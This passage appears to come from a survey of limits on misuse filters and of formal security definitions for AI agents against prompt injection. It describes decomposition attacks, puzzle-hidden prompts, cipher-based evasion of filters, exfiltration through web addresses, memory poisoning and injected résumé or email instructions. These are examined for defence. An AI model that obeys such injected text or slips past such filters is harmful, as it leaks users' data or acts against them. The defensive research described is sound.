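A provider could instead watch for requests that add up to something harmful, but it would have to examine them together. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) contains 253 harmful tasks for agents, split into six parts on average. Given each part alone, three safety filters labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. If a filter's errors on different parts were independent, all parts of a six-part task would pass about 83% of the time.

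Monitors with access to all of an attacker's requests do better, but the timing of an alarm matters. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives credit only for alarms within a certain window, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything early. One of its harder tests inserts an unrelated harmless request between consecutive parts of the task.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, study an attacker who spreads the parts of a harmful task across accounts that the provider can't connect. In their threat model, the task needs a set of pieces, and the attacker wins by collecting all of them. The provider sees every request and every known link between accounts, has unlimited computing power, and may even know which piece each request supplies.

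Even this provider can't know who combines the answers. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a three-piece task. The accounts may belong to one attacker or to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking. The provider's records are identical in both cases, so any rule it follows must treat them alike.

If the attacker has only one attempt, a defence can still work when honest users ask for these pieces from established accounts, because the provider can then be strict with new accounts. If honest requests also come from new accounts, blocking more attacks means blocking more honest users. For example, a provider that may refuse only 1% of such requests, and can't tell attackers from honest users, would let all four pieces of a task through about 96% of the time. Sun and colleagues prove that if the attacker can retry, attack success approaches 100% for any fixed low refusal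 rate.

They tested ten defences on 91 tasks that a program could check. Each defence was allowed to refuse at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many honest requests. An attacker who learned only from seeing which requests were blocked succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan.

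The result depends on the assumption that attackers can open new accounts that defenders can't link to each other. This is realistic for a service that accepts anonymous sign-ups and much less so for one that verifies identities. Sun and colleagues conclude that defenders need reliable links between accounts, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers. The attack also works only for tasks that can be split into pieces that enough honest users also request to hide the attacker's requests.

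### Behaviours that keep some probability

Developers usually make a model safer by training it to give bad answers less often. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a prompt can bring back any behaviour that this training has reduced but not removed. Their argument has three premises:

1. The model's probability distribution over texts is a mixture αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, in which P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well and α is greater than zero.
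2. The two components stay distinguishable. Each further sentence drawn from P₋ adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probabilities under P₋ and P₊, however long the text already is.
3. P₋ behaves badly after every prompt, with an average score of at most γ on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), where γ is negative.

It follows that some prompt pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and that this prompt needs no more than about

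$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences. (Here ε is only a small margin.) A language model continues a text in the way that best fits what came before, so a prompt typical of P₋ shifts weight towards P₋. Suppose that ln(1/α) is 20 and β is 5, which are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated. The bad component then starts with odds of about 1 to 485 million. Each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, so the components are level after four sentences, and after five the bad one is far ahead.

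The result depends mainly on the premise that the two components stay distinguishable. A positive α is a weak assumption on its own, because language models assign some probability to almost any text. If a long text made the components behave alike, further sentences would stop shifting the weight between them.

Nobody can extract these components from a real model, so it is unknown whether deployed models meet the premise. As a stand-in, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to express unwanted attitudes. About three sentences of text from this copy led the original model to express the same attitudes, close to what the formula predicts. But the experiments covered agreeableness and views on immigration, and dangerous technical knowledge may not behave like an attitude.

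The theorem leaves defenders several options. They can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that no competent bad component exists, change the model's internal activity while it runs, or refuse to release bad answers. Choosing the best of n answers helps little, because it adds only ln(n)/β sentences to the length in the formula, or 1.4 sentences for n = 1,000 and β = 5. Limiting prompt length would hardly work either, since a limit of a few sentences would make the model useless for most purposes.

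VALID avoids the problem because its cap comes from a guide that the prompt can't influence. A bad answer is still possible, but VALID limits its probability.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) extended this work in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* by testing whether filters can remove the harmful output that remains after training. They let filters query a range of models an increasing number of times. The rate of harmful output fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter. However, they identified harmful output by keywords, which can also flag harmless text, such as a refusal that names the forbidden subject. Part of the remaining rate may therefore be labelling error. Even if the rate provably can't reach zero, it could still be too small to matter.

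### Filters that read only the output

Glukhov and colleagues also made two arguments in 2023 that no filter can reliably recognise forbidden content. One uses Rice's theorem. Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, so a filter can't always tell whether a program written by a model is malicious. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives limits on AI security from a related result, Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

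Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also covers only filters that must classify every program correctly. A defender can therefore permit only programs that a checker has proved safe, although this excludes some harmless ones.

The other argument does apply to texts of limited length:

1. The model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher.
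2. A transformed text is as forbidden as the original if the user can reverse the transformation.
3. The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.

For any output that the filter permits and any text that it forbids, some reversible transformation turns the forbidden text into the permitted output. The user may know how to reverse it, so the filter would have to forbid this output too. The same reasoning applies to every other output, so the filter can only permit everything or nothing.

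The result applies only when the filter doesn't have access to the transformation. Many deployed systems inspect the prompt as well as the answer, and the instructions for a cipher usually appear in the conversation. Glukhov and colleagues say that the strict result doesn't cover filters that inspect both. An attacker who doesn't yet know the forbidden text also can't design a transformation that turns it into a particular innocent sentence. They would normally use a general cipher, whose output looks like gibberish, and a defender can refuse to release text that the filter can't interpret. This would block some legitimate uses, such as encrypting a file.

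### Requests hidden behind a puzzle

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that even a filter that reads the prompt can fail. They prove that for some language models, no fast filter can distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that:

1. The filter runs much faster than the model.
2. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that anyone can create quickly but that take a long series of steps to solve, and using more computers doesn't shorten the series.
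3. Innocent prompts vary enough in their wording to hide a message.
4. The model looks for hidden messages, solves the puzzle and obeys the instructions it finds.

In the standard puzzle, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. The creator chose n as the product of two primes, p and q, and can use them as a shortcut. If n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver performs ten squarings and gets 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but the creator can subtract multiples of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 from that exponent. This leaves 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With realistic numbers, the solver might need billions of squarings and the creator only a few thousand multiplications.

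The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, which makes it look like random bits. A program that generates innocent prompts uses random bits to choose each word, so the attacker gives it the encrypted request instead. The resulting prompt reads normally. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

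Deployed filters are usually faster than the models they protect, and cryptographers widely believe that time-lock puzzles exist. But it is unrealistic to assume that the model does all this decoding. Ball and colleagues constructed the model for their proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue, however, that attacks that once looked artificial later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016, and that some models already behave differently during training.

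The theorem therefore concerns models that the defender doesn't trust, and it rules out only a filter that works for all of them. A developer can inspect the model's internal activity or give the filter as much computing time as the model. If the hidden request leads to readable instructions for something harmful, a filter on the output can still catch them. Rewriting every prompt would also destroy many hidden messages, although Ball and colleagues prove that some would survive if watermarks can survive the same rewriting.

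Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. In this theorem the puzzle is in the answer, which counts as harmful because of what the puzzle conceals. The result depends on the assumption that no efficient procedure can recognise the harm. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem in cryptographic terms and explains that the assumption is needed because a computable function that defines harm would itself be a filter. Ball and colleagues agree that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem applies better to a business plan whose bad effects appear only years later than to a recipe for explosives.

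*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses these results to argue against any general procedure for certifying AI systems, but grants that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. VALID shows how a restriction helps. Its filter checks whether a model trained on permitted text gives an answer a high enough probability, not whether the answer is harmful, and a computer can calculate that probability exactly.

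## Formal definitions of security against prompt injection

An attacker can inject any text, but the developer decides what an agent can do after reading it. A program outside the model can block a tool call without evaluating the text that led to it. Threat models for agents therefore mostly don't restrict the attacker's text. They specify which channels the attacker can write to, which tools the agent has, and what the attacker can observe.

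### Channels and tools instead of distances

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives an informal version of this approach as advice to users. An attacker can steal data through any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Being able to load an image is enough communication, because the agent can put a secret in the image's web address. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", adds that a user can tell a model to ignore malicious instructions but can't be confident that this works against every possible wording.

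Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule that allows an unsupervised agent to do at most two of three things within one session: process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change state or communicate externally. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages and the user's whole inbox must therefore either write only to trusted recipients or wait for the user to approve each draft. Meta warns that such designs can still fail, for example when a user approves a draft without reading it.

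Narisetty and colleagues set out the threat model that is now standard in research. The developer's system prompt and the user's messages are trusted, and everything else is untrusted, including web pages, tool results, stored memory and messages from other agents. The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows the whole design, including the defence, and can adapt to it, but can't change the language model's parameters or the code that enforces the rules. This threat model follows Kerckhoffs' principle and has no perturbation budget. Its weak point is that it treats the user's messages as trusted, even though a user may paste in text that an attacker wrote.

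### Defining the attack

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gave the first formal definition of a successful attack. In its setup, an application joins an instruction sᵗ to data xᵗ, written sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ, sends the combined text to a language model f and returns the answer f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ). For example, a hiring manager's instruction might ask whether an applicant has enough experience, with the applicant's résumé as the data.

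The attacker chooses a different task, with its own instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ, and uses an attack 𝒜 to turn the original data into

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{A}(x^t, s^e, x^e)$$

A prompt injection attack succeeds if the application carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. For example, a job applicant could hide text in a résumé that makes the model answer "yes" regardless of what else the résumé says. The attacker may add any text to the data but can't change the instruction or the model.

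Liu and colleagues could use this definition to score attacks, but it covers a single query, with no tools and no sequence of actions. It also doesn't define a secure application.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026) object in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that this definition ignores context. For example, a recipe on a website contains instructions from an outside source that a cooking assistant should follow. The objection is stronger against filters that flag every instruction in outside text than against the definition, because an agent that follows the recipe is still doing the user's task.

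Under Siu and colleagues' own definition, an indirect prompt injection occurs when an instruction from an unauthenticated source causes an action that doesn't serve the user's objective. Checking this requires knowing which inputs acted as instructions, where they came from and whether the action serves the objective. The researchers represent this knowledge with oracles, which are idealised functions that always return the right answer. Real systems can only approximate them.

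Their full definition of a secure action has four conditions: the agent pursues an authorised task, each action serves that task, instructions come from authorised sources, and data flows only where permissions allow. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) proposes basing benchmarks on the same four conditions.

The formula of Siu and colleagues requires every action to serve the user's task, but it also waives the condition on sources whenever an action serves the task, so that condition never excludes anything. Suppose that text on a recipe website tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to charge for the ingredients, and the agent does so. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user should choose the card, but the purchase satisfies their formula because it serves the user's task.

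### Security games and the limits of a warning

Cryptographers often define security as a game that an attacker should have almost no chance of winning. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, define three such games for agents. In each, the user's request is harmless and the attacker controls some untrusted text:

- In the instruction game, a document that the agent has to summarise also tells it to output a marker, a string that has no place in the summary.
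- In the retrieval game, the agent receives another customer's record, which contains a secret marker.
- In the tool game, the output of one tool tells the agent to take a forbidden action.

The attacker wins if the marker or the forbidden action appears in the agent's output. A program can check this by searching for a string, so the games need no judge.

The games are instances of a more general definition based on noninterference. In its classical form, noninterference means that what an observer sees doesn't depend on secret inputs. Alpay and Alpay apply the idea to the attacker's text, which should have almost no effect on whether the agent breaks its policy. Let Bad(Y) = 1 if an output Y breaks the policy, let O be the attacker's text and O₀ a harmless text, and let L(O) be the information in O that the policy allows the agent to use. For every efficient attacker, the definition requires

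$$\Big|\Pr[\text{Bad}(Y)=1 \mid O]-\Pr[\text{Bad}(Y)=1 \mid O_0]\Big| \le \epsilon \quad \text{whenever } L(O)=L(O_0)$$

Here ε limits the change in the probability of a violation, whereas in image research it limited the change to the input. The permitted leakage L lets the agent do its work. For example, a summary may depend on the document as long as the document can't cause a violation.

Many developers put untrusted text between delimiters and add a warning that the model should treat it as data. Alpay and Alpay prove that this enforces nothing, in the sense that the marker is still in the model's input. By contrast, if a program deletes the marker before the model reads the text, the model can output it only by inventing it, which happens with some small probability δ. If the deletion fails in a share q of cases, and a separate check on proposed actions misses a share r of the violations,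 the probability that a forbidden action takes place is at most

$$r\,\big(q+(1-q)\,\delta\big)$$

With q = 5%, δ = 0.1% and r = 2%, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. A warning deletes nothing, so q = 100%. Without a separate check, r is also 100%, so the limit is 100%, which is no guarantee. The limit of 1 in 1,000 holds only on average, because an attacker who finds a wording that the deletion program misses can use it every time.

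A warning might still change what a model does. Alpay and Alpay tested two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on eight tasks per game. The table shows how many of the 16 attacks in each game succeeded.

| Defence | Instruction game | Retrieval game | Tool game | Total of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Delimiters and a warning | 1 | 9 | 11 | 21 |
| Deleting other customers' secrets | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
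| Deleting forbidden tool names | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All of these together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 18 and 21 is too small to show that warnings do harm, but the warnings clearly didn't solve the problem. The perfect score for the combination is also weak evidence, because the defences could target the exact kinds of marker that the test used, and an agent that revealed a secret in other words would have passed. The undefended models never obeyed the injected text in the instruction game, so that game couldn't show whether any defence helps.

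### Why noninterference is too strong

The definition in *AgentSecBench* requires a policy, written for each application, that lists violations and permitted information. Classical noninterference needs no such list, but it rules out many useful agents.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability, whoever sends them. The assistant's reply differs depending on whether the user is free on Tuesday or Thursday. What an outsider sees therefore depends on the user's private data, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it works as intended.

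The usual remedy is declassification, in which a policy names the information a program may release. This again requires a policy for every task, and the policy describes what the agent may release rather than what an injection adds.

An agent's model can obey an injected instruction without giving the attacker any new information. For example, if an attacker's email orders a calendar assistant to send the user's availability and the assistant obeys, the attacker learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed. Calling an agent insecure whenever its model obeys an injected instruction would be simpler, but that definition would count this case as a security failure.

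### Relative security

Dongol instead compares the agent with a version of itself that can't be tricked. The definition applies to agents in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. The model carries out steps such as summarising an email, and a runtime monitor allows or denies each tool call and each read of untrusted text.

The reference agent has the same plan and the same monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks only what the reference agent would also leak. The agent's own behaviour when it ignores such instructions therefore replaces a written policy.

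To make this exact, Dongol defines a leak as a pair of runs. For a run tr, let Sec(tr) be the user's secrets, Act(tr) the attacker's input and Obs(tr) what the attacker observes. Two runs leak the difference between secrets σ₁ and σ₂ if

$$\text{Sec}(tr_1)=\sigma_1,\quad \text{Sec}(tr_2)=\sigma_2,\quad \text{Act}(tr_1)=\text{Act}(tr_2),\quad \text{Obs}(tr_1)\neq\text{Obs}(tr_2)$$

In other words, the attacker does the same thing in both runs but sees different results, and so can tell σ₁ from σ₂. The agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair of real runs, two runs of the reference agent also leak the difference between σ₁ and σ₂. Each reference run must start with the same stored memory and trusted inputs as the real run it matches. The attacker's input must be the same in both reference runs, but it can differ from the input in the real runs. An injected order to send the calendar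 in the real runs can therefore be matched with a genuine meeting request in the reference runs.

The concept of relative security comes from research on processors. To save time, a processor executes some instructions before it knows whether the program needs them, and the Spectre and Meltdown attacks used this speculation to extract secrets. A program is relatively secure if speculation leaks nothing that ordinary execution wouldn't.

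### Account numbers, calendars and reset codes

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email. The plan is to look up the user's account number, read the email and write the summary. The agent can also fetch web pages. The email comes from an attacker and tells the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's site with the account number in the web address. The agent does so before it writes the summary.

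If this agent runs twice with the same email, once with account number 1111 and once with 2222, the attacker's server receives a request containing 1111 in the first run and 2222 in the second. The reference agent makes no web request in either run, whatever the email contains, so no pair of reference runs matches this leak. The agent is therefore not relatively secure, and a developer can use the two runs as a test.

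Now suppose the monitor withdraws web access as soon as the agent reads the email. The model still tries to fetch the page, but the monitor denies the call and the attacker sees nothing in either run. The user gets the summary as before, because the plan didn't involve using the web.

Two more agents show where relative security and noninterference differ. The first agent's user has authorised it to send the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. It receives an email that doesn't request a meeting but contains an instruction to send the calendar, and it complies. The user didn't authorise this, but the reference agent would have revealed the same calendar in reply to a genuine request. The second agent also holds a reset code left over from another task, and the injected instruction is to include the code in its reply. The reference agent wouldn't reveal the code in response to any email.

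| Agent | What the injection reveals | Could the reference reveal it? | Noninterference | Relative security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser with web access | Account number | No | Fails | Fails |
| Summariser that loses web access | Nothing | No | Holds | Holds |
| Meeting reply | Calendar | Yes | Fails | Holds |
| Meeting reply with a reset code | Reset code | No | Fails | Fails |

### Observation, control and injection

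Whether an agent is relatively secure depends on the threat model, which Dongol describes along three axes.

*Observation* is what the attacker sees. An event-level attacker sees the content and order of the calls that reach them. A step-level attacker also sees when each step happens. Another version of this attacker sees refused requests or which pages the agent reads.

Timing can reveal private information even under a strict monitor. Suppose the user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injection tries to send private data before the reply goes out. The monitor allows this only if the data is identical to the approved reply. In that case the reply leaves one step early, so an attacker who can measure the time learns that the two match. An event-level attacker sees the same reply either way and so cannot tell whether they match.

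The event level can also miss a secret that affects the number of messages, because it compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker between reads.

*Control* is the attacker's power to choose which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them. The resulting calls may use anything in the agent's memory. A proof that covers every such choice doesn't rely on the model's training. However, the model must obey on a schedule fixed in advance, which can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses. Real models may not meet this restriction, because anything in a model's context could affect whether it obeys.

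An *injection* occurs when the model follows instructions in untrusted text. In the simplest case, the model makes one tool call. In a more general case, it runs a small program, which may overwrite data that the plan uses later. Some agents keep untrusted text away from the planner and have a second model, which has no tools, answer questions about the text. An injection can then corrupt only the second model's answers.

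### The fence theorem

A fence is a rule by which the monitor withdraws tools when the agent reads untrusted text, as in the safe version of the summariser. The fence theorem states that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

1. At the first read of untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and never gives any of them back.
2. An injection that the model obeys produces only one tool call, and its timing follows a preset schedule.
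3. The attacker is an event-level attacker, who sees neither timing nor refusals.
4. The run eventually ends.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. The model can obey an injection only after reading it, and by then the monitor has withdrawn the tool, so it denies the call. The denied call changes neither what the attacker sees nor the monitor's state, so the reference agent waits during that step. Every other step comes from the plan, and both agents execute it identically. Each real run therefore has a reference run with the same secrets, attacker input and observations.

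A guarantee based on a certified radius assumes a limit on the attacker's text and depends on the classifier's behaviour near one input. The fence theorem allows any text and requires no information about the model's parameters, but applying it restricts which tools the agent can use. A cautious developer has to assume that an injection could make the agent call any tool that reaches the attacker, so an agent that must reply after reading an email would lose the ability to send its reply.

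A fence that works by withdrawing an agent's sending tool must take effect no later than the first untrusted read. A barrier against Spectre can go just before the code that leaks, because the programmer knows where that code is, but an injected call can come at any moment after the model reads the injected text. If an agent reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and only then loses the tool, the model can send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. If the agent loses the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, the model can still use that interval to send any private data already in memory.

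In the Rule of Two, Meta suggests that an agent can browse the internet first and then permanently switch off communication when it turns to internal systems. According to Dongol's analysis, this is safe only if the agent holds nothing private while it browses, but the user's first message may already contain private information.

An assistant that handles requests indefinitely needs its tools back for each new one. If the monitor returns them while an old email is still in the model's context, the model can later follow instructions in that email. Dongol proves a version of the theorem for such assistants in which the monitor returns the tools only at the start of a new session with an empty context. This version also requires that the model eventually stop following injections, because otherwise the plan would never advance.

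The theorem also assumes that a trusted program carries out the plan, that the model can't bypass the monitor and that a fresh session carries nothing over from earlier ones. The SpAIware attack on ChatGPT violated the last assumption. A malicious page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, which it loaded into every later conversation. In Dongol's model of the attack, the guarantee holds again if the monitor treats loading that memory as another read of untrusted text.

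### Verdicts on 25 agents

Dongol applies the definition to 25 small agents, each built to isolate one feature of a defence. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the security of the other six depends on what the attacker sees or on a further assumption. Isabelle, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified all the results. Claude Code, an AI system, wrote most of the proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines, and humans checked the definitions.

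Most of the ten secure verdicts cover only the injection in the example. For instance, the meeting assistant is secure against an order to send the calendar, but this doesn't show that it would withstand other orders. The verdict is much stronger for the agent that gives up its sending tool before it first reads untrusted data, because that verdict covers every injection that consists of a single call.

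Several results show when common safeguards work. A monitor that allows one outgoing message per run protects the user if the plan sends its message before reading any email. If the plan reads the email first, an injection can use the one allowed message to send the reset code, and the monitor then blocks the user's own reply. If the user approves the next use of the sending tool rather than a specific message, an injection can use that approval to send something else. Approving the exact message prevents this, though the timing leak remains.

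Spotlighting marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it. For any marking that keeps different texts distinct, some possible model recovers the original text and obeys it. Spotlighting is therefore secure only if the model respects the marks, which the proof has to assume and can't establish. *AgentSecBench* reached the same conclusion about warnings by a different method.

Dongol also models a reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An outsider files a public issue that tells the agent to publish private data in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. A fence that withdraws the pull-request tool once the agent has read the issue stops the attack, but if the user asked the agent to fix the issue, it may also block the fix.

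The machine-checked proofs guarantee that the verdicts follow from the definitions, but they can't show that a real product meets the assumptions, for example that every tool call passes through the monitor.

### What an agent can do and still pass

An agent whose monitor denies every call is relatively secure, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't make any calls either. Developers therefore have to test separately whether the agent still completes its tasks. An agent whose plan gives every secret to anyone who asks is also relatively secure, because an injection can't make it reveal anything it wouldn't already reveal.

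Dongol partly addresses the problem of a careless plan. If the reference agent reveals at most certain information, such as the calendar, then a relatively secure agent reveals no more than that. A developer can therefore check what the plan itself discloses without considering injections, and the result also holds for the real agent.

Removing tools can even make a relatively secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan sends a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection makes the agent reveal the same secret through a web request. The agent is relatively secure because the reference leaks the secret too. If the developer removes the sending tool but leaves web access, the reference no longer leaks the secret, but the real agent still does. The agent is now insecure because only the injection exposes the secret, even though the secret is no more exposed than before.

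A more serious limit is that the definition covers only leaks. *SPA* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent follows the user's plan exactly but takes the destination of a bank transfer from text that the attacker wrote, such as an email or invoice. The text needn't contain any instruction. The user loses money even if the attacker learns no secret, so relative security doesn't address this hijacking. Siu and colleagues aim to cover it, but their oracles would have to determine whether each action serves the user's task. The tool game in *AgentSecBench* covers forbidden actions, but a transfer may be a permitted action even when the account is wrong.

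The definition also doesn't apply to agents that choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, such as research agents that decide which page to open from what they have just read. These agents have no plan fixed before they read untrusted text, so there is no reference agent to compare them with. Tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, are out of scope too, because the request may carry the user's data.

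With so many exclusions, a developer needs to know whether a proven defence covers the intended application. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) proposes nine dimensions for describing injection attacks, so that developers can specify which attacks they need to stop and researchers can specify which ones their defences cover. The paper uses these dimensions to identify gaps in the coverage of nine widely used benchmarks. New test cases aimed at specific categories revealed successful attacks that the original cases had missed.

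The definition can also miss leaks within its own scope, because it compares secrets two at a time. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a user's four-digit PIN once and learn whether the guess is right, but an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN. With the reference agent, an attacker can tell any two PINs apart, such as 1234 and 5678, by guessing one of them. The attacker can therefore distinguish every pair of PINs with either agent, so the real agent counts as relatively secure. But the injection reveals the PIN, whereas a wrong guess rules out only one of 10,000 possibilities.

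Dongol closes this gap with uniform relative security. The attacker's input to the reference agent must now come from a fixed rule α, which depends only on the attacker's input to the real agent:

$$\text{Act}(trv_i)=\alpha\big(\text{Act}(tr_i)\big) \quad \text{for } i=1,2$$

Here tr₁ and tr₂ are the real runs, and trv₁ and trv₂ are the matching reference runs. The rule can't depend on the secrets. If it produces the guess 0000, the reference agent answers "no" for both 1234 and 5678, so the reference runs don't match the real runs, which leak the whole PIN. Any other fixed guess fails in the same way for nearly all pairs of PINs, so the agent isn't uniformly secure. The fence theorem already meets this stricter standard, because in its proof the reference agent receives exactly the attacker's original input.

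## Systems that enforce those definitions, and what they leave uncovered

Several research groups have built runtime monitors around ordinary language models and report attack success rates near zero. Most of those rates come from a single benchmark with a fixed list of attacks, and the protected agents often complete fewer tasks than unprotected ones.

### The cure for SQL injection

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website might build a database query by pasting a visitor's name into a line of SQL, the language of database commands. A visitor who typed SQL instead of a name could make the database run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, not by getting better at recognising malicious input. The program first sends the query with a gap where the name belongs. The database works out the query's structure before it receives the name,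 so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a value.

Narisetty and colleagues explain why this fix doesn't carry over to language models. SQL has a grammar, so a parser can tell a command from a value. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, in a language with no such grammar, and its training teaches it to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably made current models keep instructions and data apart, though this doesn't prove that every possible model would fail.

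A tool call has a grammar consisting of a tool's name and a list of arguments, and ordinary program code can check both before the call takes effect. In 1972 James Anderson wrote that a monitor that does this kind of checking must check every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough to verify.

A simple rule for the monitor is to forbid consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied rules of this kind to a plain agent running on GPT-4o. Its average task completion rate across four simulated settings fell from 84% to 42%, because many ordinary tasks involve reading something and then acting.

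### One email in CaMeL

CaMeL avoids some of this loss by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in 2025, building on Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the system and describes its parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the title of a talk to the address in the organiser's latest email.

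1. The planner, a language model, receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the title there.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags the text with its source and the people who may read it.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
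4. The interpreter stores the address in a variable that keeps the email's tag. The planner sees neither the email nor the address.
5. Before the message goes out, the interpreter passes the proposed call, its arguments and their tags to a policy. The policy is a small function that returns "allow" or "deny".

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return text where the program expects an address, and the program has no forwarding step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar task in a small formal programming language and finds that the injection can't change the message's subject or body either. A theorem about that language guarantees that changes to untrusted data never affect a value labelled as trusted.

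An injection that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address is harder to stop. The program runs as planned, but the title goes to the wrong person. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL adds the tags, which let a policy block sending anything to an address that came from an email.

But the organiser's real address would have the same tag, because the tag records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The policy must therefore block the user's task, require the user's approval, or allow the message because its content isn't sensitive. Allowing it is reasonable if the message contains the title of a talk, but reckless if it contains a bank statement.

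CaMeL's program exists before any untrusted text arrives, so it is the kind of fixed plan that relative security requires.

### Labels in FIDES

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also keeps untrusted data out of the planner's context. But FIDES doesn't need a complete program in advance. Its planner chooses one tool call, learns something about the result and then chooses the next.

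Every piece of data has an integrity label, which is "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. Combined data is untrusted if any part of it was, and only people on the lists of all its parts may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document and Ben, Cem and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cem may read a text that draws on both.

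When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. To summarise three emails for a colleague, the planner fetches them, has an isolated model write the summary into another variable, and passes that variable to the messaging tool. One policy can require that the choice of tool and recipient be trusted, while letting the message contain untrusted text. Another can require that every recipient be on the data's list of readers.

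Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what the text says. For example, a user may ask the agent to add a meeting to the calendar whenever an email requests one. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no and show the planner only that answer. An attacker can force a "yes" but can't fit an instruction into it, so whoever writes the policy may accept the risk. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their tests because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it, so their results don't show how well it works.

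Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which rules out copying secret data to a public place but not leaks through the agent's choice of actions. They considered noninterference, which would also cover those leaks, but found it too restrictive because it would ban nearly every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

### Rules in Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks only its tool calls. It allows a call only if the tool's name and arguments match a rule, such as "Slack messages may go only to alice". The model that chooses the actions still reads untrusted text and may well obey it.

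In their main example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in Alice's to-do email. A language model writes the first policy from the request alone, and the policy allows only a search for that email. The task is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy model proposes adding tools for reading email and using Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy model limits posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to do so, and the monitor blocks the call because no rule allows sending email.

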